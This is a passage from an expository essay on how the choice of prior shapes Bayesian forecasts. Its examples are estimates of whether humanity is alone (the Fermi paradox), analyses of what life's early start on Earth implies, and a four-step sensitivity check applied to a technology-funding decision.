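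Sandberg and colleagues give a physical argument for such a wide prior. If life had to begin with a chance arrangement of molecules, the waiting time could grow exponentially with the size of the arrangement. Moderate uncertainty about the size would then make the rate uncertain by hundreds of orders of magnitude. This is a better reason for a wide prior than ignorance alone, though the choice of 50 is still a judgment. They also avoided that choice by drawing each factor at random from published estimates, which gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

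Their paper contrasts this approach with an earlier argument in which the physicist Max Tegmark used a log-uniform prior over the typical distance between civilizations. If there are no other civilizations in our galaxy, that distance is more than about 10²¹ metres, and the edge of the observable universe is only six orders of magnitude further out. Tegmark concluded that a second civilization in the observable universe is unlikely, because there are infinitely many orders of magnitude beyond its edge. But the probability depends on where the prior stops. It is 30% if the prior covers 20 orders of magnitude beyond our galaxy and 6% if it covers 100. Brian Lacki proposed replacing Tegmark's prior with a bounded one that is flat on the logarithm of the logarithm.

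One criticism of this kind of model is that it treats the factors as independent. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel showed that enough correlation between them can affect related arguments about why no other civilizations are visible. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible causes of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts sterilizing whole regions, and found modest effects.

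Many different priors support the main conclusion, that an empty sky should not be surprising, because it requires only substantial probability in the lower tail. The 38% figure depends much more on the prior's shape.

### The origin of life

Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, and many scientists have taken this as a sign that life begins easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011) tested that inference in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, using a model in which life has a constant but unknown chance of beginning per unit of time.

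A selection effect makes the evidence weaker than it looks. Intelligent life took billions of years to evolve, so people could only have found themselves on a planet where life began early enough. In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, life began 0.2 billion years after it first could have, and it had to begin within 3 billion years for humans to exist by now. If life begins very easily, such an early start is almost certain. If it begins very rarely, the start is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 3 billion years, so the chance of one this early is 0.2/3, or 1 in 15. The evidence therefore favours a high rate over a very low one by at most 15 to 1. In their two conservative cases, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1.

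They then applied the optimistic case to three priors over rates from 0.001 to 1,000 origins per billion years. One prior is uniform in the rate, one in its logarithm and one in its reciprocal. These are the same three choices that gave such different estimates of the effort needed for an unbuilt technology.

| Prior spread evenly over | Chance of less than one origin per billion years, before the evidence | After the evidence |
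|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Logarithm of rate | 50% | 12% |
| Reciprocal of rate | 99.9% | About 99% |

Only the forecaster with the log-uniform prior learns much, and the 12% figure depends on the range that prior covers. Each order of magnitude added at the bottom of the range has one-fifteenth the weight of one at the top, so extending the range far enough downwards would make a very low rate likely again.

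Other papers have reached similar conclusions. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, disputed an earlier analysis that had put the chance of life beginning above 13% with 95% confidence. Brewer found life's early start on Earth "far from conclusive" and consistent with life having begun only once in the universe. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, compared optimistic, pessimistic and agnostic priors and found that the choice of prior affected the result most. A large number of habitable planets would not by itself show that life is common.

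*An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) notes that Spiegel and Turner fixed the minimum time needed for intelligence to evolve at a few trial values, which may weaken their analysis. The paper's own analysis slightly favours intelligence being rare, at odds of 3 to 2.

These timings also matter for the Fermi paradox. Sandberg and colleagues mention the selection effect but do not update on life's early start. If that early start were 15-to-1 evidence against very low rates, their 38% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe would fall to about 5%. At 1.1 to 1, it would fall only to 36%. Moderately strong evidence can greatly shift even a prior that covers hundreds of orders of magnitude, provided the prior gives enough probability to both answers.

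### Checking a forecast

A forecaster can take four steps to test how much a conclusion depends on the prior. This paragraph applies them to the running example, after $10 billion has been spent without success.

1. Choose the number that the decision needs. For a funder, this is usually the value of an extra dollar, which is much less sensitive to the prior than the average cost.
2. Fit several curves to the same judgments, such as a box, a log-normal and a Pareto prior. Those judgments should concern amounts of effort close to the ones being forecast, since curves that agree only about a distant end-point can differ severalfold nearby.
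3. Raise the upper bound a thousandfold, then try a two-peaked prior. In the example, the break-even benefit of $2.1 billion a year rises to $4.1 billion with the higher bound and to about $11 billion with the two-peaked prior.
4. See whether the decision changes. A technology worth $20 billion a year justifies more spending under all five priors. One worth $3 billion a year does so under the original box, the log-normal and the Pareto, but not under the larger box or the two-peaked prior. The funder then needs evidence about whether moderate difficulties are plausible and how high the cost could go.
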